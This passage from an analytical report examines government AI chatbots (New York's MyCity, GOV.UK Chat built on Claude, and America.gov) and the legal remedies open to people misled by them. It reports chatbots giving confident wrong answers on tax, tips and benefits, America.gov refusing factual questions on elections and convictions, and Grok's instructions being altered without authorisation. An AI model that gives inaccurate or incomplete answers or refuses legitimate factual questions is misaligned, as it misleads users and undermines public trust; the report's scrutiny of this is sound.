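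Her most natural argument is estoppel, the rule that a party cannot go back on a statement after someone else has reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. Estoppel often succeeds between private parties, but American courts very rarely apply it against the government.

In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the insurance company handling a Pennsylvania healthcare provider's Medicare claims wrongly told the provider, several times when asked, that it could keep certain federal grants without reducing its claims. The government later demanded about $71,000 back. The US Supreme Court left open whether estoppel could ever apply to the government, but found that the provider had not met even the ordinary test for estoppel. The provider had lost only money it should never have received, and the Court expected a business taking part in a public program to know the rules.

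The Court also counted it against the provider that the advice was oral. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that putting advice in writing makes its author think about it and allows other people to review it. A chatbot's answer is in writing, but no official has thought about it and nobody reviews it before the user reads it. A court could therefore treat it as written advice or decide that it lacks the thought and review that make written advice worth relying on.

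*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) was harder on the citizen. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The staff gave him an out-of-date rule and an out-of-date official document. He took extra work as a school bus driver, exceeded the real limit and lost six months' pension, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not have the money. The Constitution allows payments from the federal treasury only when Congress has authorised them, and an official's mistake could not replace that authorisation.

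This constitutional rule applies to federal money, so it does not decide the case of the café owner, who wants to avoid a city fine rather than collect a benefit. But New York's courts take a similar approach to cities. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), a developer put up a 31-storey building in Manhattan with a city permit, although the zoning rules allowed only 19 storeys on part of the site. The state's highest court held that the mistaken permit did not stop the city from enforcing the limit, and that a careful developer would have found the error. The owner eventually had to remove 12 floors.

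The chatbot's answer is unlikely to save the café owner from a fine, since even a permit that officials had approved could not save 12 floors of a building. New York courts allow for exceptional cases, and she could cite the mayor's promises and the city's description of the chatbot as a source of official information. The city would cite its warning and the cash law, which anyone can look up.

She could instead sue the city for giving careless advice. In *McLean v. City of New York* (2009), the same court explained that a city is not liable for mistakes in matters left to its discretion. For routine tasks that leave no discretion, it is liable only if it owed the injured person a special duty beyond its duty to the public. Such a duty can arise when officials make a direct promise to someone who then justifiably relies on it. A chatbot open to everyone, with a warning above the text box,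 is a poor basis for that claim.

A few narrower rules might reduce the café owner's losses. New York's criminal law excuses a person who relied on an official interpretation by the agency responsible for the law. That defense may not help her, because the cash rule carries a civil penalty and a court might not treat a chatbot's output as an official interpretation. An employer who wrongly kept tips would have to repay them, but state law may not require extra damages if the employer had a good-faith reason to think the practice was lawful. The café owner's most realistic hope is that the city agrees to reduce the fine.

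### Advice that looks more certain than the law

The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky identified a related problem before cities had chatbots like this one. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), they examined the Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool from the US tax authority that asks taxpayers questions and then tells them, for example, whether they can claim a deduction. They argue that such tools rely on "simplexity", which means presenting complicated law as though it were simple without changing the law.

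An ordinary leaflet can do this too, but Blank and Osofsky think automated guidance is more persuasive because it is personal, immediate and free of qualifications. A taxpayer might read in a leaflet that most people in her position can claim a deduction, whereas the tool tells her that she can. If the simplified answer is wrong for her, she has more reason to believe it than she would a leaflet, but may have no more right to rely on it. The burden also falls unequally, since wealthier taxpayers can pay for professional advice that may protect them from penalties.

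The MyCity chatbot shared these features but failed in a different way. Officials write the questions and answers in a tool like the tax assistant, so they can find a misleading simplification and correct it for everyone. No official wrote the chatbot's answer about tips, which reversed the law rather than simplifying it. Correcting one web page would not necessarily have fixed that answer, and another user might already have received a different one. This makes Blank and Osofsky's concern about reliance more serious and their main remedy, greater care over how the tool explains the law, harder to carry out.

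### Why Air Canada had to pay

A Canadian airline passenger did much better than the café owner could expect to. In November 2022, after a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Its answer was that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as another page of its website explained, and it refused to pay.

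In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue and careless, and that reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable argument. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

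The tribunal also found that Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the airline's other page, even though the chatbot had linked to it. That reasoning would undermine New York's advice to double-check everything. However, the decision does not bind other tribunals or American courts, and New York's warning was clearer than anything Moffatt had seen.

The two cases also differ in what a remedy would do. Air Canada could compensate Moffatt without breaking any law or harming another customer, whereas a city that honoured its chatbot's answer on vouchers would be letting landlords turn away tenants whom the law protects. At the March 2024 panel, Commissioner Kim mentioned the airline's trouble and said, "That can't happen to government". He meant that government had to keep the public's trust, but his words also largely describe how courts treat such claims against government.

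### Who should carry the risk

The best argument for protecting government is that elected legislatures decide what the law is and how to spend public money. If wrong advice bound the state, a careless or corrupt official could create an exemption that nobody had voted for. A chatbot could create thousands, and the rules that applied to each person would depend on how they had worded a question. In *Richmond*, Justice Anthony Kennedy also worried that governments would give less advice if they had to pay for their mistakes, leaving the public worse off.

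But the citizen carries the risk of a tool that the state chose, advertised and could have tested. New York hoped the chatbot would reduce the time people spent waiting for an official. If the city keeps the savings and business owners pay for the errors, it has less reason to look for them. Offenhartz quotes Jevin West, a University of Washington researcher, as saying that people place a different level of trust in government. Adams relied on this trust when he promised correct answers.

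Kennedy's practical concern is also weaker here. If a personnel office stopped answering questions, people like Richmond would have nobody to ask, but a city that withdrew an unreliable chatbot would still have its web pages and telephone lines. It could also offer a more limited tool, such as the chatbots Los Angeles used, which had carefully selected content and no large language model.

Federal tax law offers a compromise between binding the government to every wrong answer and leaving the person who relied on it with the whole loss. The tax authority must cancel a penalty caused by wrong written advice from its staff if the taxpayer asked in writing, gave adequate information and reasonably relied on the reply, but the tax itself remains due. New York could adopt a similar rule for its chatbots. The café owner would have to start accepting cash but would not pay the fine, while workers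 could still recover their tips and tenants could still enforce their rights.

This would cost the city little beyond the fines it gave up, and it would meet most of the constitutional objection because the legislature would have approved the exception. It would not help an owner who had to repay workers or compensate a tenant. The city would also have to keep a record of each conversation, or give users a copy, so that people could prove what advice they had received but could not make it up.

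New York has no such rule, but in 2025 the city council required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the tools that agencies use, take complaints from the public and arrange corrections. The city was supposed to create it by June 2026 and had budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that the office existed.

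## GOV.UK Chat: a government assistant built on a company's model

Seven weeks after New York took its chatbot offline, the British government began offering one to users of its official app. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other topics covered by guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) gives 26 March 2026 as the date of a quiet release and 14 May as the official launch. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that week.

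GDS had tested the chatbot on thousands of people and warned them about errors from the start. Anyone the chatbot misleads will therefore find it harder to accuse the government of carelessness than a New York business owner would have.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a man with a second home asks whether he would owe capital gains tax, the tax on an asset's rise in value, if he gave the house to his sister. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and the official transparency record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, describe how the system would handle his question:

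1. The software rejects any question containing an email address, phone number or card number, and a filter blocks inappropriate requests. GDS set these rules, so it would be responsible for turning away a legitimate question.
2. Claude classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something that government guidance can answer. Anthropic trained the model that might misread the man's intention, but GDS chose the categories and tested the sorting.
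3. An Amazon model called Titan converts the question into numbers that represent its meaning. The system looks for similar passages among about 700,000, taken from roughly 100,000 GOV.UK pages. It might find the rule on gifts between spouses, which are exempt, and miss the rule on gifts to sisters. GDS would be responsible for a poor search, and the department that wrote the page for an error in the guidance.
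4. Claude writes an answer from those passages, on GDS's instructions to use nothing else. It may still drop a condition or add a claim that the passages do not support. The cause could lie in Anthropic's training or GDS's instructions.
5. A language model checks the draft for advice, unsuitable language and poor quality, and the system withholds a draft that fails. GDS set the standards for this check and could catch the error here.
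6. The man sees the answer, links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them. Only he can now catch a mistake before he acts on it.

The check in step 5 may be less independent than it sounds. DSIT lists only one large language model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the same model may both write and check the answer. A second pass can catch some errors, but a model that misunderstands gifts to relatives when it writes the answer could make the same mistake when it checks it.

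Claude runs inside a cloud account that the Government Digital Service (GDS) controls. According to the GDS privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, Anthropic has no access to the questions or the government content used to answer them. This protects users, but it prevents Anthropic from noticing a pattern of wrong answers unless GDS reports it. GDS can read the conversations, which it keeps for 12 months, and uses automated monitoring to flag problems for its staff. But it did not train the model and cannot correct a fault in the training.

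GDS depends on other departments too. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports that GDS told them the chatbot could only be as good as the content they published. Because the chatbot covers so many subjects, GDS rules out fixes aimed at particular questions and looks for changes that work across the whole system. If the man reports a wrong answer about his sister's house, the next person to ask may still get it.

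### What the transparency record leaves out

The record lists GDS's Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner. This is close to Thompson's recommendation to appoint overseers before anything goes wrong, although the record gives only a job title, with no name or duties. A user can find a contact email address in the record but no route to compensation.

DSIT describes Anthropic's role as giving general advice on the use of its products, with some engineering support, but other entries make clear that Anthropic's model also sorts the questions and writes the answers. The procurement entry reads only "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle", so the public cannot learn from it whether Anthropic promised any level of accuracy or would pay for a failure.

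Under "human review", DSIT writes that users can see the source pages and should check them. This makes the citizen the human safeguard, with even less control over the system than the operators Elish described as moral crumple zones had over theirs.

The entry on appeals states that "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool." The chatbot cannot refuse anyone a benefit, but *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that pilot users said its answers helped them decide what to do next. DSIT probably meant official decisions, in which case the entry is correct. It still leaves out the harm a chatbot is most likely to do. A pensioner who gets a wrong answer about Pension Credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes, may never apply. She would then have no decision to appeal against, and the department that pays the benefit would have no reason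 to know about her.

DSIT published the record on 7 October 2025, before a small test in the app. DSIT had still not updated the record on 9 June 2026, almost four weeks after the official launch. It described a four-week trial with at most 2,000 users, after which GDS would remove their access. The privacy notice was also out of date in late May and still referred to test users with iPhones.

This is partly neglected paperwork, but it could affect someone trying to trace an error. GDS designed the system to allow switching to newer models, so an old record may not identify the model that produced a particular answer. The record's data protection and security assessments also date from September 2025, before the tool was open to every user of the app.

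### How often the answers are right

GDS ran two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in its earliest benchmark to 90 per cent across all topics, and credits its data scientists and better models.

Subject experts and automated tools, some of them language models, judged the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question, so 90 per cent accuracy does not mean that one answer in ten was false. But a missing condition can do as much harm as a false statement, and GDS's summary does not separate incomplete answers from false ones or give results by topic. DSIT has not released the test questions, so the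 figure is hard for outsiders to check.

The chatbot also declined to answer some questions, answering 88 per cent of those within its scope. GDS reasonably prefers a refusal to a misleading reply. The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence. GDS reports that 73 per cent of surveyed app users found the tool useful and 64 per cent were satisfied, but it analysed only 45 responses from the app pilot.

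The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on behalf of taxpayers who cannot afford an adviser, ran its own tests in May 2026. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that when LITRG asked the question about a house and a sister, the chatbot answered that no capital gains tax would arise. But the tax authority generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax despite receiving nothing.

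In another question, an imaginary pensioner with a pension of £33,000 asked whether to give back a winter heating payment. The answer began with a confident no. That would be right if the pension were the person's only income, but the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking the limit and linked to the right page. LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

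GOV.UK Chat answered a question about bank interest well. Overall, LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than GDS's 90 per cent, though from a much smaller sample. Tax matters because it is among the subjects people ask about most, along with driving and benefits.

In the seven weeks before the official launch, the chatbot handled more than 15,000 questions. If it answered them all and one answer in ten was inaccurate or incomplete, it gave about 1,500 faulty answers, or roughly 30 a day. The government hopes people will use it far more. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, takes about 100,000 calls a day, according to Computer Weekly. DSIT's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, cites research suggesting the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. If it took 50,000 questions a day, the same error rate would produce 5,000 faulty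 answers daily.

Many of those errors would be harmless, and some users would notice them. Human advisers make mistakes too, and people misread web pages, so judging the chatbot fairly would require the error rates for both. Still, GDS's onboarding screens seem too reassuring. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) says the designers wanted to be upfront about a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy", but an error in one answer in ten is not a small risk to somebody deciding whether to give away a house.

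### When wrong advice binds the tax authority

British law offers more hope than the American cases on estoppel. If a public body has promised to act in a certain way, a court may hold it to that promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. *The Quick Guide to Legitimate Expectation in Tax Cases* (Monckton Chambers, 2018) explains that the statement must be clear, unambiguous and free of any relevant qualification. A taxpayer who asks for a ruling must also put "all his cards face up on the table".

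HMRC starts from the position that advice which gets the law wrong does not bind it. Its internal manual, in HMRC's *ADML1300*, sets out six tests for an exception, all of which a person must meet. The man who followed the chatbot's answer would struggle with most of them:

| HMRC's test | The man who gave away the house |
|---|---|
| He made plain that he wanted fully considered advice, and what for | Hard to meet, because the system does not fulfil requests for advice |
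| He supplied all the relevant information | A one-line question probably leaves something out |
| The advice was clear and unqualified | The answer was clear, but it came with a reminder to check |
| He acted because of the advice | He needs evidence that he would otherwise have kept the house or waited |
| He would be worse off under the correct rule | Met, if the answer led him into a tax bill he would have avoided |
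| Enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power | Uncertain, and a demanding test even for advice from an official |

The second test conflicts with the chatbot's terms of use, in which people agree not to enter personal data (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). A careful user might therefore leave out the family and financial details that HMRC would expect to see before it stood by an answer.

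It is also unclear whether these tests apply. HMRC's *ADML1100* applies them only to advice on a person's own case, given in writing, face to face or by phone, and directs complaints about misleading published guidance elsewhere. A chatbot's answer responds to one person's question, as advice does, but draws on guidance written for everybody. HMRC's public statement is broader. According to the summary in *When can you rely on HMRC guidance?* (2023), by the accountants' body ICAEW, HMRC may be bound if a taxpayer could reasonably expect it to be and would otherwise suffer serious detriment. ICAEW lists webchat printouts among the evidence a taxpayer might keep.

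HMRC could object that it never gave the answer. GDS runs the chatbot and belongs to a different department, so a court would have to decide whether the chatbot's answer could count as a promise about tax made on HMRC's behalf. The man could reply that HMRC and GDS are parts of the same government, and that the chatbot used the government's own tax guidance.

Two cases about published guidance show what he would face. Aozora, a company that had lent money to an American subsidiary, said it had relied on a statement in HMRC's manual that a tax relief was available. HMRC argued that sophisticated taxpayers cannot rely on its interpretation because they know HMRC does not make the law. The High Court rejected that argument, according to RPC's *Aozora GMAC Investment Ltd*. As *Legitimate expectation on HMRC's guidance* explains, Aozora still lost because the judge was not convinced that the company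 or its advisers had used the guidance. The Court of Appeal also sided with HMRC in 2019.

The travel company Vacation Rentals did better because a tribunal found the guidance unambiguous and thought it would be unfair for HMRC to depart from it, according to Out-Law's *'Sophisticated taxpayer' could rely on HMRC published guidance*. Both claimants were companies with money for lawyers. A taxpayer usually has to seek judicial review in the High Court, which Mondaq's *HMRC's guidance* warns is generally expensive. The usual three-month time limit makes it harder still.

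### Keeping the evidence

Aozora's defeat shows why the man would need a copy of the chatbot's answer. The consumer organisation Which? reports that the app saves conversations for 90 days, while GDS keeps its logs for 12 months. HMRC can question a tax return after both periods have ended. A user who clears the chat loses their own copy immediately, though they can ask GDS for the data it still holds.

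LITRG notes in *Finding tax information on GOV.UK* that the National Archives keeps dated copies of ordinary GOV.UK pages going back to 2012, but nobody can look up a private chatbot answer there. LITRG advises people to take screenshots. GDS could instead let users download a dated record of each conversation, a feature New York's chatbot also lacked.

### Negligence and the disclaimer

The man might instead sue the government for negligent misstatement, a claim much like the one that succeeded against Air Canada. English law has recognised such claims since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which a bank gave a careless reference about a customer's finances. The House of Lords accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it. But the bank won, because it had given the reference "without responsibility".

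GDS has written its own version of those words. The terms in Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* state that "We do not publish advice" and tell users to get professional advice before acting. They exclude liability for negligence and for lost income or benefits, even if GDS could have foreseen the loss. The chatbot's terms add that users are responsible for checking its answers. For the Scottish government's app, mygov.scot's *Terms and Conditions* cap any liability at £100.

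Under statute, such terms cannot exclude a public body's liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions must be fair or reasonable. GDS acknowledges these limits in general language in its terms. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords held that a surveyor could not use a disclaimer to avoid liability to the buyer of a modest house who had relied on his valuation. She had paid for it, and he knew that buyers like her rarely ordered a second survey.

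GDS has the better argument for its disclaimer, because a chatbot user pays nothing and can open the source page with one tap. It also has a good argument that it never owed a duty, since it does not know who is asking or what they plan to do. But the chatbot writes each answer for the person's specific question, and the government recommends it to people who find the website hard to use and who are therefore least able to check its answers there. A court could reasonably decide either way, although courts are cautious about holding public bodies liable for financial losses, which favours GDS.

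Even a successful claim would cover only what the wrong answer cost him. If he would have given his sister the house anyway, he would still have owed the tax, and his loss might be limited to interest, penalties and the expense of correcting the mistake.

### Penalties and complaints

The penalty rules are more lenient towards him. HMRC may charge a penalty for a careless error in a tax return, but HMRC's *CH81120* defines carelessness as a failure to take reasonable care, which depends on the person's abilities and circumstances. In an example in HMRC's *CH81130*, someone who gives HMRC all the details and then follows its wrong advice should pay no penalty, though the tax is still due. This resembles the American federal rule that New York could copy for its chatbots.

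A chatbot answer from GDS does not quite fit the example, but the man could still argue that he took reasonable care. HMRC's *Spotting bad tax advice online* warns that AI chats can mislead people and tells them to check GOV.UK for guidance they can trust. Someone who asks an AI chat inside the GOV.UK app might well think he has checked GOV.UK, though HMRC would point out that he never opened the links.

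He may need to fight for this. According to Tax Adviser magazine, HMRC penalised Mark Beardwood after he relied on incorrect official guidance, and he had to go to a tribunal to be cleared. If the chatbot's answer led a user to file nothing, he would come under separate penalty rules and need to show a reasonable excuse.

A complaint costs less than a court case. According to *Insight report guidance*, HMRC's charter promises "accurate, consistent, and clear information". A dissatisfied taxpayer can take a complaint to the independent Adjudicator, but Tax Insider's *What happens when HMRC gives wrong advice*, a practitioner's account, reports that this stage alone takes at least a year and usually ends with a letter in HMRC's favour. HMRC may also send the taxpayer to DSIT, since the chatbot is not HMRC's product.

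After that, he can ask an MP to refer the case to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who can investigate both departments. The ombudsman looks for maladministration that caused an injustice, so the man would not have to prove a legal wrong. Failing to act on known errors might qualify more easily than a single bad answer. Like most ombudsmen, this one cannot enforce its recommendations. In 2024 it proposed payments to women whom the government had told too late about changes to their State Pension age, and ministers refused to pay.

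### Does the chatbot give advice?

GDS says the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice" and lists this as a safeguard. The design partly supports this. The system treats requests for advice as a separate category, checks its drafts for advice and refers people to the guidance.

The claim is harder to reconcile with how the government promotes the tool. At the launch, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall complained that people had to search hundreds of pages "to get a straight answer" and promised that the chatbot would change this. DSIT's sample questions included "What free childcare am I entitled to?" and "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" An explanation of the general rules would not fully answer either question. The transparency record itself states that users will get personalised answers and guidance tailored to their circumstances.

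The chatbot's answers are better evidence than the marketing. When LITRG's imaginary pensioner stated an income and asked whether to return a payment, the chatbot applied a rule to those facts and told the pensioner what they did not need to do. Most people would call that advice, and it comes close to HMRC's description of case-specific advice, which covers a specific aspect of a customer's tax affairs. GDS's claim accurately describes what it intended, but it is wrong about at least some of the chatbot's answers.

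There is a decent reason to keep the distinction. A tool that explains the rules can be useful without details of a person's full circumstances, and it is honest to warn users that it cannot replace an adviser. Without that warning, more people would trust it too much. GDS found that users already thought the chatbot was more capable than they had expected from a government.

But the distinction also moves risk to the public. Phone calls are one of the ways HMRC gives advice that may bind it. If the government persuades a caller to ask the app the same question instead, she gets an answer that is not advice under the app's terms, so she may lose some of the protection that came with the call.

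### An assistant that acts for jobseekers

GDS is exploring whether the chatbot could carry out simple transactions, an idea inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, and whether it could pass users to other departments' staff or AI agents. DSIT has chosen Anthropic to help build and pilot a separate assistant, which will start with people looking for work. Anthropic describes it as an agentic system, one that can take steps towards a goal, and promises "tailored advice", including career advice. The assistant will direct users to services that suit their circumstances and, if they allow it, remember earlier conversations.

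The government would struggle to defend this product by saying that it does not give advice. An assistant that stores a person's history would also make it easier to show that she had disclosed the relevant facts. But one mistake in its memory could affect all its later recommendations.

Suppose a woman claiming benefits asks for help finding work, and the assistant directs her to a full-time course, though taking it would end her entitlement. The assistant would have guided her towards losing her benefit without formally deciding anything about it. DSIT could no longer reasonably write that the tool assists no decisions, and she would need a quick way to have an official review what happened. If a later version enrolled her itself, a link to the rules would help only if she saw it before the assistant acted. GDS could require her confirmation first, but it would have to explain the consequences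 clearly enough for her to understand what she was agreeing to.

Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside GDS's staff throughout the project, so the company would know more about how the government uses its model and have more influence over the result. Under Reed and colleagues' approach, its share of responsibility should grow accordingly. The partners also want the government to be able to maintain the assistant independently, which would eventually shift much of that responsibility back to GDS. The contract should specify when the handover happens and who answers for faults that Anthropic's engineers introduced before then.

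## America.gov: who controls what an official chatbot says

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website where AI answers people's questions from official sources. Its answers to political questions changed within hours. Nobody is known to have lost a benefit because of the changes, but they showed how little the public can find out about who decides what an official chatbot says.

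### Who built it and who runs it

The National Design Studio built America.gov, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The studio is a White House office that Trump created in 2025 to improve federal websites, and the GSA provides technology and buying services to other agencies. Joe Gebbia, the Airbnb co-founder who leads the studio, named Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as two models behind the site's answers. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the site draws on about 29,000 government websites and links each answer to its sources.

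Unlike GOV.UK Chat, America.gov splits the government's role between a White House office and an agency, and it has two main suppliers. The government's personnel office also has its own chatbot for questions about the federal workforce and plans to connect it to America.gov, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026).

### What the executive order requires

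At the launch, Trump signed an executive order, *Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov*. Its main provisions are:

- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, has 90 days to tell them how to connect their services. That gives it until 28 December 2026.
- The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year. It leaves out tax filing, the intelligence agencies and the Department of War, as Trump calls the Department of Defense.
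- Agencies must finish connecting to Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, which will also verify users of America.gov.
- Linking the services must not create "a centralized Federal system of records" about Americans.

The Bureaucracy Times blog post *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) notes a gap in the last of these. Each agency may keep its own records, but a single sign-in could still create logs of a person's dealings with all of them, and the order does not cover those logs.

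Section 2(e) promises that the AI used with the site will be accurate, reliable and transparent. A user who gets a wrong answer probably cannot enforce that promise, because executive orders direct officials and presidents routinely add a clause stating that an order creates no right enforceable in court. The order that set up the National Design Studio, the White House's *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design* (2025), has such a clause. Only the president, OMB and the agencies' own managers can insist on accuracy.

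Section 2(e) uses the term "super intelligence". In another order signed that day, Trump told officials to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump Administration*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the order keeps the existing legal definition, so the new name should not release agencies from rules written for AI.

### How the answers changed

Reporters immediately tested the site on subjects where Trump disputes the record. The Associated Press account published by ABC News, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), records the first answers and a change that began before Trump had finished speaking. Lotz's *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026) and The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) cover the changes into the next day.

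| When | What users saw | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Official sources do not show that fraud changed the 2020 result | ABC News |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | No answers to "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached Trump or a jury had convicted him | ABC News |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | No answer on who won in 2020, the Capitol attack of January 2021 or Barack Obama's birthplace | Lotz |
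| 30 September, a colleague in Arkansas | Joe Biden won in 2020 | Lotz |
| 30 September | No analysis of past elections, but a clear denial that inflation under Biden was the worst ever | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Answers on all three subjects, much as at launch | Lotz |

Screenshots and reporters' notes show that the answers varied, but not why. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the site's guardrails. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) nonetheless stated as fact that the chatbot was "censored".

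The refusals could have more innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the personnel office, told Lotz that questions about elections may be near the limit of what a model treats as too political, so it answers some users and not others by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently. And the site can reuse an answer for up to two hours, so one chance refusal could reach many people and look like a policy.

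Chance is a less convincing explanation for the first change. While Trump was still speaking, the chatbot gave the same kind of refusal to questions about the election, the impeachments and the criminal convictions. A new instruction or filter would explain that more simply. Somebody probably changed the settings, but there is no public evidence of who did or whether anyone at the White House asked for it. The answers returned the next afternoon, which could mean that officials reversed the change or that the new rule never worked consistently.

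A site that promises answers from government sources should be able to say who won a presidential election, because the result is part of the official record. It can still be sensible to keep a government service out of politics, for example by having it give no opinion of the president. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the guardrails could be pushing answers towards what the president or his party wants. Outsiders cannot rule that out while the instructions remain secret.

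In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from the supplier xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. GSA could publish America.gov's instructions too, with the date of each change and the office that approved it. If the studio controls the instructions, the public may have a weaker right to see them than if GSA does, because the Freedom of Information Act covers GSA but may not cover an office inside the White House.

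The site saves no conversations, according to its privacy page. This protects people who ask about debts or illnesses, but it leaves a misled user with even less evidence than one in New York or Britain would have. GSA may also have no way to find and warn others who received the same answer.

### A doctor's 37 questions

On the day of the launch, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a conference that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and CBS News's medical correspondent, put 37 questions to the site on autism, vaccines and other subjects for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She found that it got some answers right and others wrong.

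Her test does not provide an error rate for the site. One doctor chose the questions and judged the answers within about a day of the launch, and the subjects included some of the most disputed in American health policy. The election answers also show that someone else might have received different replies to the same questions.

More importantly, the test shows that the health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, as Gounder points out. In November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on autism and vaccines to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, although many large studies have found no link. A chatbot that accurately summarised that page would mislead a parent, but a test that only compared its answer with the source would mark it correct.

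### Four places where an answer can go wrong

Suppose a parent asks America.gov whether a vaccine causes autism and gets a misleading reply. The fault could lie in any of four places:

| Source of the fault | What would have happened | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The right pages reached the model, but it misread them or added a claim | Google or xAI, or the government by changing models |
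| Retrieval | The system found an old or irrelevant page and missed the right one | Whoever runs the search, the studio or GSA |
| Instructions | A rule told the model to avoid the subject or limited what it could say | Whoever writes the instructions, the studio or GSA |
| Official source | The system accurately reported a page that was itself wrong | The agency that published the page, here the CDC |

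The parent sees only the reply and the links, not the model's instructions. Comparing the reply with the linked page might show that the model added something. If the page supports the answer, she cannot easily tell whether the system failed to use a better page or the agency published a bad one. In the election case, the earlier answers show that the system could find the relevant facts, so the search was probably not at fault. But outsiders cannot determine which of the remaining explanations is correct without knowing which model replied and what instructions it had.

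The official source deserves more attention than the other three because an administration can use it to change the chatbot's answers without changing the chatbot itself. On the first day, the site attributed recent global warming mainly to human emissions and cited federal climate pages, though Trump calls climate change a hoax. If officials rewrote those pages, the answer would probably change too. Every part of the AI system would have worked as intended, and neither Google nor xAI would have done anything wrong.

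Official sources can also conflict. The site called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which is still the department's name in statute, although the president prefers a different one. An official has to decide which source takes priority, and the public should be able to see that decision.

The Information Quality Act of 2000 offers a modest remedy for a faulty page by letting people affected by inaccurate information from an agency ask the agency to correct it. But courts have generally refused to review an agency's reply, so the parent would be asking the CDC to overrule itself. The act also predates AI chatbots, and it is unclear how it would apply to an answer that nobody stored.

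### Which federal systems count as high-impact

The main federal rules on AI come from two memoranda that OMB issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Both bind agencies, but neither gives citizens the right to sue.

M-25-21 puts the strictest duties on high-impact AI. A system falls into this category if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their access to government services. An agency must then:

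- test the system before using it;
- assess its likely effects in writing;
- monitor its performance;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- consult users and the public.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the system.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after determining in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB and review it regularly. Limited pilots can also be exempt from the safeguards, but a website open to the whole country would be hard to classify as one.

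Each agency also decides whether its own system is high-impact, and it has reasons to decide that it is not. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that a month earlier the personnel office had advised agencies that some uses of AI to support the evaluation of job applicants probably fell outside the category. A narrow reading of "principal basis" lets an agency exclude any system whose output a human considers alongside other information.

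### What suppliers must provide

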